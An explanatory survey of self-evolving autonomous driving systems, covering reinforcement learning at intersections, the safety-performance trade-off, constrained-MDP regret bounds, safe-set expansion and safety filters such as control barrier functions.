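# Safety and performance trade-offs in self-evolving autonomous driving systems

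## What self-evolving driving systems are and why their learning carries risk

A self-evolving driving system is an automated driving system that keeps improving after deployment by learning from what it, or other vehicles in its fleet, encounters on the road. Most automated cars do not do this. *EvoAD* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that driving systems built around a single neural network usually stay frozen after training, so they will probably repeat the same decision, mistakes included, whenever they meet the same scene, until someone collects new data and retrains them. A system that learned from its own driving could correct such mistakes sooner. But it would also be changing how it drives around people who never agreed to take part, and some of those changes could make its driving worse.

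### Where the term comes from

The term comes mainly from a group at Tongji University in Shanghai. In *A Survey on Self-Evolving Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) defined self-evolution as a system's ability "to evolve autonomously towards a better performance", and found that the driving algorithms of the time still lacked a mechanism for it. They looked for one in the closed data loop, in which vehicles record their driving and engineers or their software pick out the cases that went badly. The company then retrains the model on those cases and sends the new version back to the vehicles, which record more driving. They judged the existing platforms of this kind not yet mature enough to support self-evolution.

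Several papers from the same group followed. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) approached driving safety through self-evolution mechanisms in *How to Guarantee Driving Safety for Autonomous Vehicles in a Real-World Environment*. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) named the difficulty common to all of this work, the safety-performance trade-off, in *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*. It is hard to keep a learning car safe without taking away its ability to improve.

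In *Evolutionary Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue for self-evolution on the grounds that a policy trained once, before sale, cannot cope for long with an open environment. An open environment here means roads where situations arise that the designers neither listed nor trained for. The experience of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives this argument some support. Its cars kept running into situations they were not prepared for as the service spread to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

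### Learning to take a gap

The Tongji papers mostly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The unprotected left turn, where a car must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back, is enough to illustrate this. Of the 21 driving behaviours catalogued in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), this turn has the heaviest safety demands. The car has to find a gap in the oncoming lane, keep clear of pedestrians on the crosswalks and stay stable through the curve while obeying the signal and the right of way.

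*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) reduces such turns and crossings to a repeated choice between waiting and going. The car stands at an intersection without signals, its path already fixed, and cannot stop once it goes. The *state* is what the car observes at a given moment, represented here as an overhead map with the heading and speed of every vehicle on it. The *action* is to wait or go. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to what happens: +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 for each time step of a fifth of a second. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, here using a neural network.

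For each state and action, the network estimates the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting a little less (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is at most one). The policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed. Isele and colleagues ran 250,000 simulated attempts for each type of intersection.

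If a car always picks the action with the highest estimate, it may never correct an estimate that is too low. For example, if the estimate for "go" in a four-second gap is too low, the car never goes in such a gap and never gets the experience that would correct it. Training therefore needs *exploration*, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections* (Isele and Cosgun, 2017) sets the rate of random actions at 0.05, or one decision in twenty. This is harmless in a simulator but would be dangerous on a street. The paper's network has five options, one "go" and four lengths of "wait". If random picks fall evenly among the five and the car decides five times a second, it has about a 40 percent chance of pulling out at random during a ten-second wait, regardless of traffic.

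The reward is itself a source of danger because it sets how much crash risk the system will accept to save time. With the 2017 numbers, immediately entering a gap with crash probability *p* has an expected reward of (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. Waiting ten seconds for a perfectly safe gap takes 50 steps and reduces the reward to 0.5, so going immediately has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below about 4.5 percent. Isele and Cosgun set the collision penalty at −1 instead of −10, which raises the break-even point to 25 percent. Both figures ignore discounting and the time spent in the crossing itself. The reward values are chosen to make a network learn, and nobody would defend either break-even point as a judgement about human life.

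Increasing the penalty is the obvious remedy, but *Real-time Cooperative Vehicle Coordination at Unsignalized Road Intersections* (2022) warns that a large penalty can keep the system from exploring better decisions and leave it with a timid, inefficient policy, while a small one encourages aggressive driving. Later designs add more terms to the reward. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) weights forward progress at 1.5, speed at 0.5, a collision at −5 and arrival at +10, and *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) includes a term for predicted risk. All of these designs combine safety and speed in a single score. The alternative, used in most of the theory, is to maximise reward subject to a separate limit on danger.

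### What caution costs

Caution can make a car much less likely to cross a busy intersection in time. Isele and colleagues compared their learned policy with a standard cautious rule, which lets the car go only when the computed time to collision exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to the lowest value that caused no crashes in simulation. On a plain left turn, caution caused only a small delay. The rule took 6.97 seconds on average and the learned policy 5.24, and both got the car across in more than 99 percent of trials. On a six-lane crossing in heavy traffic, the rule still caused no crashes, but it got the car across within the 20-second limit in only 39.2 percent of trials, not far above the 29.9 percent for a car acting at random. The learned policy succeeded in 98.46 percent of trials and crashed in 0.84 percent, or roughly one crossing in 120.

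The conflict between safety and learning is sharpest in dense traffic. A car that takes only the gaps it has already found safe never learns whether shorter ones are safe too, and it may wait at a busy crossing until the traffic thins. Trying shorter gaps would let it learn, but may cause a crash. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* that a wide margin causes negligible delay in sparse traffic, whereas in dense traffic a driver may have to accept a margin of a few metres or wait unacceptably long.

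The car could avoid some of this risk by learning from recordings instead of its own attempts. Isele and Cosgun tried this with about a minute of sensor data from a real junction in California, on which a human observer had marked when a turn would be safe. The resulting policies levelled off at about 80 percent success on a second recording. A recording also leaves out how other drivers respond to the car, and whether a short gap is safe or deadly depends largely on whether the oncoming driver brakes.

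Another option is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and blocks those it predicts to be dangerous. Isele and his colleagues trained each network on 20,000 simulated runs with such a filter and recorded no collisions during training. They conceded that the filter also blocks some safe actions, so the final policy may fall short of the best one.

A car can also use its own movements to probe other drivers. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a planner does this during a simulated left turn to test whether an oncoming driver will yield. In 20 runs, it had no collisions and a 5 percent deadlock rate, while one of the planners it was compared with got stuck and another waited needlessly. Zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true crash rate as high as 14 percent. Such probing gives the planner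 information about one driver at one moment and need not change its policy.

Slower driving is not always safer. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 91 simulated unprotected left turns. As it approached the conflict, the system was extremely cautious in 66 percent of cases and aggressive in 10 percent, and it crashed in 2.6 percent. A poor policy can thus be both slow and dangerous. Isele and colleagues found that their learned policy beat the cautious rule at every threshold they tried, once they counted both crossing time and crashes. Learning can eventually improve both safety and performance, but the hard part is the period when the system is still gathering experience.

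### Three ways to evolve

The public's exposure during that period depends on where the learning happens. On-vehicle learning, the most literal form of self-evolution, changes the driving policy while the vehicle is in use. Yuan and colleagues proposed a framework for this, meant to run with passengers aboard, and tested it in simulation. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports field tests in which a human expert could take over. When an obstacle vehicle cut in, the expert typically braked hard. Over nine cycles of driving and fine-tuning (further training of an existing network), the policy learned to steer around behind the obstacle instead. Exploration improved the policy here, since imitation alone would have kept the hard stop.

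Companies with fleets can instead work by release, where engineers retrain and test a fixed software version away from the road and then send it to the vehicles. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the data systems, data mining and closed-loop methods behind this approach. People do much of the work, so the approach is only loosely "self-evolving", but it fits the 2023 definition's link to the data loop.

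EvoAD takes a newer approach, leaving the trained driving model unchanged and building up a memory of past drives. After each drive, the system stores the scene, the path it took and a score for how that path turned out. When a similar scene comes up, it retrieves the record, and a small additional network corrects the planned path. On a benchmark of recorded scenes, its score rose from 90.6 out of 100 in the first round to 93.4 in the fifth. The main test was easier than real driving, though, because the memory came from the same scenes that the system then planned again, and a car on a real road never meets exactly the same situation twice.

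Only on-vehicle learning explores on public roads by design. Under the release route, each car drives a fixed policy, and any deliberate trial and error takes place in a simulator. The memory route falls between the two. It takes no random actions, but a corrected path is new to the car, and the system learns from the outcome. A new release is also untried in real traffic on its first day.

### Harm during learning and harm after it

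*Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) defines safe reinforcement learning as seeking high reward while respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment". The two stages carry different risks. During learning, a car can cause harm by trying a gap in traffic that is too short. After learning, the updated car may drive less safely than the old one, even if nobody was hurt in training.

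Reducing the first risk does not necessarily reduce the second. In *A Safe and Efficient Self-evolving Algorithm for Decision-making and Control*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported training without a single collision on a simulated highway, but this result covers only the learning phase. Moving the learning off the road, as releases do, removes almost all of the first risk but leaves the second unchanged.

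Forgetting is the best-documented form of the second risk. Neural networks store everything they learn in the same parameters, so training on a new task can overwrite what they learned for an old one. Isele and Cosgun trained networks on one type of intersection, then fine-tuned them on another. Performance on the first type dropped, although some of the old skill survived. The problem remained nine years later. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark that compares each updated planner with the deployed checkpoint, the version in service before the update. In one run, the old planner passed 32 test scenarios and the fine-tuned one passed 17. The fine-tuned planner passed 4 scenarios that the old one had failed, but failed 19 that the old one had passed.

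### What counts as performance

Papers on the trade-off use "performance" to mean at least three things, and a method can improve one while hurting another. The most common meaning is speed and progress, which covers how long a turn takes, how far the car gets, and whether it ends up in a deadlock. Most reward functions measure this.

Success in new situations is closer to the purpose of self-evolution than fast learning is, and a system that learns quickly can still perform poorly in them. In the 2017 experiments by Isele and colleagues, a network trained briefly on left turns across one lane succeeded in 96.3 percent of those turns but only 76.3 percent of left turns across two lanes.

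Operators also care about availability, meaning where and when the service runs. Waymo stopped its freeway rides for two months in 2026 and resumed them in July in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, after a software update for construction zones, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). By 21 November, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California had banned the cars from its freeways and the company had suspended interstate driving nationwide. Withdrawing the cars is a blunt safety measure, and it also stops the system from gathering freeway experience that might have improved it.

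### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can establish what a learning method guarantees, provided that their assumptions about traffic hold. In simulation, a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, and researchers can count the crashes, but the other drivers are models. Those models can be accurate in aggregate, and Liu and colleagues matched Michigan's human crash rate to within about 3 percent. Recorded driving supplies real scenes, but the other road users usually don't react to the car under test. Tests on physical vehicles add real sensors, tyres and delays, but usually involve few runs. Liu and colleagues had the resources to check only two skills on a Tesla.

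Deployed fleets provide evidence from real traffic, including situations no one thought to test, but outsiders seldom see what changed between software versions. Statistical and regulatory assessment is used to judge how much evidence is enough. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that demonstrating human-level safety could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and a self-evolving system may change many times before it has driven that far.

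## Theory: what safe learning costs in performance

The standard model for learning under a separate limit on danger is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each action brings a reward and a cost, and the learner must find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost under a fixed limit. Researchers can use this model to prove how much performance a learner gives up to stay within the limit.

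### A limit on expected cost

The model has S possible states, A possible actions, and a fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The learner does not know these probabilities. It acts in episodes of H steps, and one episode might be one approach to a junction. If r is the reward and c the cost at each step, the problem is to

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d,

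where E is the average over everything chance might bring and d is the limit. Suppose that a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and that nothing else costs anything. The expected cost is then simply the probability of a crash, and d = 0.001 permits one crash per thousand crossings.

The best policy under such a limit may have to choose between actions at random. Suppose a car has only two ways of crossing. The cautious way never ends in a crash. The bold way saves ten seconds but ends in a crash twice in a thousand crossings, and the limit is one. The fastest permitted policy is to toss a coin before each crossing and drive boldly on heads, which averages exactly one crash per thousand crossings. Nobody would license such a car, even though it meets the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) points out that, because the optimal policy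 may have to be random, the usual method of solving decision problems can fail. That method works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state. Two methods that do work are linear programming, with the frequency of each state and action as the unknowns, and Lagrangian relaxation, which many practical algorithms use.

### Putting a price on risk

Lagrangian relaxation turns the limit into a price. It introduces a number λ, the *multiplier*, and looks for a policy that maximises expected reward minus λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds d. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give a version of the procedure that runs as follows:

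1. Start with λ = 0 and find the policy that maximises r − λc. This is an ordinary problem without a constraint.
2. Compute the expected cost of that policy.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (expected cost − d), where η is a small step size, and reset it to zero if it has gone negative. The price rises when the policy is too dangerous and falls when it is safer than it needs to be.
4. Repeat, and at the end choose at random among all the policies found along the way.

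In the two-policy example, the ten seconds saved are worth 0.5 under the reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2017, so the bold policy is no longer worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.5 / 0.002 = 250. They set the crash penalty at 10 by hand. Here the designers instead choose an acceptable crash rate, and the procedure finds the penalty that enforces it.

However, the Lagrange multiplier keeps oscillating around 250. Just below 250, the algorithm chooses the bold policy, which exceeds the risk limit, so the multiplier rises until the algorithm switches to the cautious policy and the multiplier falls again. Half of the policies it tries carry twice the permitted risk, and only their average complies. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have observed such oscillation in practice. The oscillation also weakens what can be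 proved about safety. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the net violation for their Lagrangian algorithms, which lets a very safe episode cancel a dangerous one, whereas for their linear programming algorithms they could bound the total violation without such cancellation.

Even when only the excesses are counted, the constraint still limits an average. A policy satisfies it if its *expected* cost is at most d, so at d = 0.001 a car can crash about a hundred times in 100,000 crossings without violating it. Setting d to zero would forbid crashes, but the methods that avoid violations during learning need a known policy whose cost is strictly below d. Cost can't be negative, so their proofs don't apply to a car with a crash limit of zero.

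A stricter alternative is to limit the cost of each decision. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* because individual unsafe decisions can do harm, and under their constraint a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one. An action counts as safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to also offers a safe action. This rules out pulling into a junction behind a queue, for example, which has no immediate cost but may leave the car stranded in the path of cross traffic. Their algorithm does not know at first which actions are safe and commits violations while it learns, but they prove that the total violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. The limit applies to an action's average cost, so a permitted action can still exceed it on a given occasion.

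### From few violations to none

The usual measure of performance lost during learning is *regret*, the total shortfall in reward compared with using the best permitted policy from the start. If regret after K episodes grows like √K, the total keeps rising, but the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. After four times as many episodes, the total has doubled and the average has halved.

Efroni and colleagues showed in 2020 that a learner can achieve this rate under constraints. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, keeps a set of all the models of the world that fit the data so far. Before each episode, it picks the most favourable model in the set and follows the best policy for it. If that model is too optimistic, the episode produces data that correct it. This optimism helps exploration, but it applies to danger as well as reward, so OptCMDP treats a risky manoeuvre as acceptable until the evidence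 rules it out. Its bound on total violations also grows like √K.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm, OptPess-LP, that avoids violations by being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It raises its estimates of both for actions it has seldom tried, and the increases shrink as it tries those actions more often. It needs a *safe baseline policy*, a trusted policy whose expected cost is known and below the limit. The learner follows the baseline until the raised estimate of the baseline's cost falls to halfway between its true cost and the limit. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose raised cost estimates are within the limit. With high probability, every policy it uses meets the constraint, and regret still grows like √K. If the learner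 knows that a safe policy exists but not what it is, a second algorithm keeps total violations below a constant, however long the learning lasts.

In practice OptPess-LP is extremely timid. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the surcharge on cost but is optimistic twice over, about the reward and about how the world responds to actions. With high probability it also commits no violations, and its regret is at most of the order of

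S H³ √(A K) / (C̄ − C̄_b),

leaving out logarithmic factors. C̄ is the permitted cost, called d above, and C̄_b is the cost of the baseline. The gap between them is the room the learner has for experiments. A baseline that already uses up almost all of the permitted risk leaves almost none for trying anything new.

Suppose the limit is one crash per thousand crossings and the baseline crashes 0.2 times per thousand, so the gap is 0.8. With a baseline that crashes 0.6 times per thousand, the gap halves to 0.4 and the bound on total regret doubles. The bound on average regret per crossing also doubles. Because this bound shrinks like 1/√K, bringing it back to its earlier value takes four times as many crossings, such as 400,000 instead of 100,000.

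This applies to the guarantee, and actual learning can behave differently. When Bura and colleagues tried several baselines on their test problems, the less conservative ones, which leave a smaller gap, led to somewhat *lower* regret, probably because they also earn more reward while in use.

The test problems were tiny, one of them a ring of three states and another a media buffer that holds at most 20 packets. The bounds are useful for showing which quantities make safe learning harder, but they give unrealistically long learning times when applied to traffic. In the proof, DOPE follows only the baseline for roughly the first S²AH⁴ / (C̄ − C̄_b)² episodes. For a crude junction with 1,000 states, two actions (wait or go) and 100 steps (20 seconds at five decisions per second), even the wider of the two gaps above would require about 3 × 10²⁰ crossings before the car first departed from the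 baseline.

### The improved bounds of 2024 and 2026

Yu and colleagues reduced the factor H³ in DOPE's bound to H^2.5, which makes the bound ten times smaller for a 100-step crossing. DOPE's proof allows for maximum uncertainty in future reward at every step. Yu and colleagues used the fact that the total variance over an episode is limited, so the uncertainty cannot be large at every step. This let them use a smaller penalty on untried actions without losing the guarantee. The bound still depends on the baseline gap in the same way.

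In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) asked how many episodes it takes to find a policy within ε of the best one. If the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, no more than learning without a constraint requires. If it must respect the limit fully, the number rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the widest margin by which any policy can stay under the limit. Halving ζ therefore quadruples the number of episodes. Vaswani and colleagues had already proved a matching lower bound for learners that can query a simulator at will, so no algorithm can avoid this increase in the worst case. The guarantee of zero violation covers only the final policy. A car learning in traffic also needs a guarantee for the policies it uses while learning, which may break the limit.

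The latest result changes the conclusion of the worked example. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, observe that the baseline's gap may be much smaller than the widest gap any policy could reach. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore spends its early episodes looking for a safer baseline with at least half the widest possible gap, then starts improving performance from there. Its regret grows like √T/ρ + 1/(gρ), where g is the original baseline's gap, ρ is the widest possible gap and T is the number of episodes. They prove that no algorithm that stays safe throughout can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

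For example, with a million episodes, g = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, a bound of the older form, √T/g, is 100,000, ignoring constants. Halving g doubles this to 200,000 but raises the new bound only from 11,000 to 12,000. A poor baseline thus causes a one-off loss, provided that a much safer policy exists and the car can find it. This suggests that a self-evolving car should learn to drive more safely first and faster afterwards.

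MA-OPS also uses random choice to stay within the limit. Before each episode, the algorithm calculates a worst-case cost for the candidate policy. If this is over the limit, the algorithm follows the baseline with just enough probability to bring the average down to the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.001 crashes per episode, the baseline's rate is 0.0002, and the candidate could crash three times in a thousand episodes. The baseline then drives about 71 percent of episodes and the candidate drives the rest. Every episode counts as safe in the proof because the limit applies to the average, although a passenger driven by the candidate may face three times the allowed risk.

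*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the safety limit by a margin that shrinks as learning goes on. Total violations then hardly grow, even when safe episodes cannot cancel dangerous ones, but the bound on regret rises from the √T rate to T^(5/6). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(5/6) is 100,000.

### Growing the known-safe region

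The algorithms above treat every state as separate, so they learn nothing about a 5.9-second gap from a thousand safe crossings with a six-second gap. *Safe-set expansion* assumes that similar behaviour has similar consequences, which lets the learner extend the set of known safe behaviours in small steps. Sui and colleagues introduced the approach in 2015 with SafeOpt, and similar methods work well for controllers with a handful of adjustable settings. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extended it to learners that build a model of how their surroundings respond.

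ActSafe starts with a set of policies that it can take to be safe. From its data it computes a best estimate of how the system behaves and a range of uncertainty around that estimate, and it keeps every model within the range. The pessimistic cost P of a policy is its expected cost under the worst of these models. A new policy joins the safe set if it is close enough to some policy already there, that is, if

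P(old policy) + D(old policy, new policy) ≤ d,

where D is the most that the expected cost could change between the two.

Suppose a car already accepts gaps of six seconds, where the crash probability is at most 0.0004, and the limit is 0.001. If shortening the gap by a tenth of a second can add at most 0.0002, the car may try gaps down to 5.7 seconds, where the worst plausible risk is initially 0.001. Once the car has crossed at 5.7 seconds often enough to lower that estimate to 0.0006, it may try gaps of 5.5 seconds. It stops trying shorter gaps when the true risk is so close to the limit that another step could exceed it.

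The learner has to seek out this information, because a car that only pursues reward within its safe set may never visit the edge, where new data would extend the set. ActSafe therefore first tries the safe policies whose results are most uncertain, and only then pursues reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is close to the best one that a chain of safe steps can reach from the starting set.

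That qualification matters for a left turn across a divided road. A car can wait safely at the line or in the median opening, but anywhere in between it would be in the path of oncoming traffic. A car that starts from the line and moves its waiting point forward a little at a time will stop at the edge of the lane and never reach the median, even if waiting there is the best way to make the turn. More data will not help, because the points in between really are dangerous. Someone has to program in the median as a waiting point, or add to the starting set a policy that uses it.

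In simulated tests on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, ActSafe incurred no penalties for unsafe behaviour while exploring, whereas a version without the pessimism did. However, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than its unsafe competitors. The safety guarantee did not carry over to learning from camera images with neural networks. In that setting, As and colleagues first let the system practise for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, because a network with random starting weights cannot yet distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. ActSafe then broke the safety limits much less than earlier methods did, but it still broke them sometimes.

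### When constraints do not slow learning

It would be easy to conclude that safety always has to be paid for in slower learning. A problem from control theory shows otherwise. In the *linear quadratic regulator*, the state x of a system changes according to

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + w_t,

where u is the control and w is random noise. One can think of x as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, u as a steering correction and w as gusts of wind. The controller has to keep both x and u small, and pays a penalty of q·x² + r·u² at each step. It does not know a and b. The safety constraint is that the expected next position, a·x_t + b·u_t, must always lie between two fixed boundaries.

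Without the safety constraint, the best possible regret after T steps grows like √T. With it, the regret of earlier algorithms grew like T^(2/3), which for a million steps is 10,000 instead of 1,000. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) presents an algorithm that achieves √T and is safe with high probability. It first explores for about √T steps, using a controller known to be safe and adding small random variations. After that there are two cases.

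If the noise is small compared with the distance to the boundaries, the car can use the best unconstrained controller and correct it only when necessary to stay within them. Over T steps, the car makes corrections in at most about T^(−1/4) of the steps and loses about T^(−1/4) in performance each time, so the total loss is at most about T × T^(−1/4) × T^(−1/4) = √T. In a million steps, it corrects at most about 3 percent of them.

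If the noise is large, the car repeatedly reaches its boundaries, which helps it learn. An ordinary linear controller sets u = −K·x, so u is always proportional to x and the car can learn only a − bK from the data. When a boundary forces a different control, u is no longer proportional to x, so the car can estimate a and b separately with less deliberate exploration. Its error then shrinks like 1/√t, and the resulting losses again add up to about √T.

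The result holds for a one-dimensional system with constant a and b. The noise must not produce extreme values too often, and the car must start with a range for a and b and a safe controller. The comparison is with the best linear controller truncated at the boundaries, and another kind of controller may perform better. An earlier paper by the same two researchers obtained √T only for sufficiently large noise.

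Zuo and colleagues found a similar effect in their model with separate states. Ruling out unsafe actions can also rule out the situations in which results vary most, which helps the learner tell good policies from bad ones faster. For example, a car that never overtakes on a blind bend doesn't need to learn how such attempts turn out. But they also prove that the learner can't avoid the extra work of finding out which actions are unsafe.

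### The assumptions in traffic

All of these proofs assume that the probabilities of what happens after each action stay fixed while the car learns. MA-OPS lets the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but not these probabilities. In traffic they change with the weather, the season and the city, and other drivers may start to exploit a car that they have learned will always yield. The penalty on untried actions shrinks with the number of times the car has tried them, however long ago. After a change in traffic, the car could therefore treat outdated estimates as its most reliable ones.

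A learner must also know the cost of its actions or be able to observe it. ActSafe takes the cost function as given, while OptPess-LP and DOPE estimate it from experience. Crashes are hard to learn from because they are rare. A manoeuvre that ends in a crash once in a thousand times has a 61 percent chance of causing no crash in 500 tries. OptPess-LP allows for this by adding a margin to its cost estimates, but in a problem the size of the junction example, the margin for a single action falls below one in a thousand only after the car has tried that action in the same state more than 10¹⁷ times. Designers can speed up learning by counting near misses, such as a short time to collision, as costs. The guarantee then covers near misses, and it covers crashes only to the extent that the two are correlated.

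The safe baseline is the most plausible of the assumptions, since a company will normally have an older version or a rule-based driver to fall back on. But the proofs require the baseline to have a known expected cost, or at least a reliable upper bound on it, and cautious driving does not guarantee either. The open-source system Autoware.Universe drives cautiously but crashed in 2.6 percent of its simulated left turns, so it would not qualify as a baseline under a limit of one crash in a thousand.

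Safe-set expansion depends on smoothness, meaning that a small change in behaviour has only a small effect on what happens next. Traffic is not always smooth in this sense, because the outcome can depend on whether an oncoming driver brakes or a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Engineers can allow for this by assuming that risk may change quickly, but the faster the change they assume, the smaller each step of the expansion becomes. If they assume too slow a change, the car may enter an unsafe situation while its calculations still show it to be safe.

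Finally, most of these results require the learner to be able to try again, because they divide time into episodes that restart under the same conditions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) instead studies average reward over an unlimited run, which is closer to how a car drives, and the amount of data needed still grows with 1/ζ². Junction crossings are perhaps the closest thing driving has to episodes, but the traffic is different each time and a serious crash cannot be undone.

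## Theory: what a safety filter can and cannot guarantee

A limit on average cost still allows occasional crashes during learning. A safety filter instead checks each action against a model of the car and its surroundings, and the policy can explore freely among the actions that pass. The main attraction for a self-evolving system is that the safety proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even for a network with random weights and after any policy update.

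*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by how they handle unsafe actions. *Replacement* substitutes a fallback such as braking. *Projection* picks the closest safe action, and *masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as Isele and colleagues did at intersections. In tests on a pendulum and a small drone, all three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best results on average although it is the simplest. All three need a model that covers everything the real system might do.

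### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, h, measures how far the car is from danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For example, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, minus the smallest clearance the designers will accept. At every time step the filter requires

h(t+1) ≥ ρ·h(t),

where the designers choose ρ, a number from zero to just under one. With ρ = 0.9, the car may use up at most a tenth of its remaining clearance per step. It can come ever closer to the boundary, but it never crosses it if the model is exact.

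A car needs many steps to stop, so checking one step ahead is not enough. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) therefore puts the condition inside *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, applies only the first control and then plans again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, use this combination to protect a driving policy while it learns:

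1. The policy proposes a target position a few metres ahead.
2. The controller computes the path it would take to reach the target.
3. The filter checks that every predicted step meets the barrier condition, and that the path ends in a state from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe.
4. If the check fails, the filter looks for another target that passes, such as one that leads round the obstacle.
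5. The vehicle applies the first control of the path, and the process starts again.

No model is exact, however. Suppose that h can end up lower than predicted by at most ε at each step. The condition then weakens to h(t+1) ≥ ρ·h(t) − ε, and applying it repeatedly gives

h(1) ≥ ρ·h(0) − ε

h(2) ≥ ρ·h(1) − ε ≥ ρ²·h(0) − ε(1 + ρ)

h(3) ≥ ρ·h(2) − ε ≥ ρ³·h(0) − ε(1 + ρ + ρ²).

After t steps the bracket contains 1 + ρ + … + ρ^(t−1), a geometric series that adds up to (1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ). Hence

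h(t) ≥ ρ^t·h(0) − ε(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ).

Suppose the car starts with one metre to spare, ρ is 0.9 and the model is off by at most two centimetres per step. After ten steps the bound guarantees 22 centimetres. It is negative from the eighteenth step, so at 20 steps per second the guarantee lasts less than a second. In the long run the bound tends to −20 centimetres. Each step shrinks the earlier errors by a tenth, so together they can add up to at most ten times the largest single error. Designers must therefore add a margin of at least ε/(1 − ρ), here 20 centimetres, to the clearance that the filter enforces.

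Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the margin needed from four centimetres to two metres, but the car then approaches obstacles more gradually. With ρ = 0.5, the car may use up half its clearance in one step and then be unable to brake hard enough at the next.

The bound also holds only if the vehicle starts in a safe state and the optimisation finds a solution at every step. If a cyclist appears and no path satisfies all the constraints, the theorem no longer applies. The error must also have a known upper limit. Cosner, Culbertson and Taylor (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, studied random disturbances with no such limit and could prove only a bound on the probability of staying safe over a limited time. Finally, the theorem covers only the sampling instants. At ten metres per second and 20 checks per second, a car moves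 half a metre between checks, which is enough to clip the corner of an obstacle. When Li and colleagues ran a fixed controller of this type on a physical vehicle, it completed only 85 percent of its runs round a corner with two obstacles, and it hit one of the obstacles.

### Keeping a safe manoeuvre in reserve

*Reachability analysis* computes every state a system could reach. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff apply it to other road users. Their software computes each road user's *occupancy set*, all the places where that road user could legally be at a given future moment. A planned path is safe if it avoids all these sets.

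The sets grow quickly. Pek and Althoff assume that other vehicles can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². Ignoring speed limits, such a vehicle could be anywhere along a five-metre stretch after one second and a 20-metre stretch after two. In dense traffic the sets soon cover the road, and hardly any long plan passes. The remedy is to approve only the first part of a plan and attach an escape manoeuvre, called a *fail-safe trajectory*, which ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

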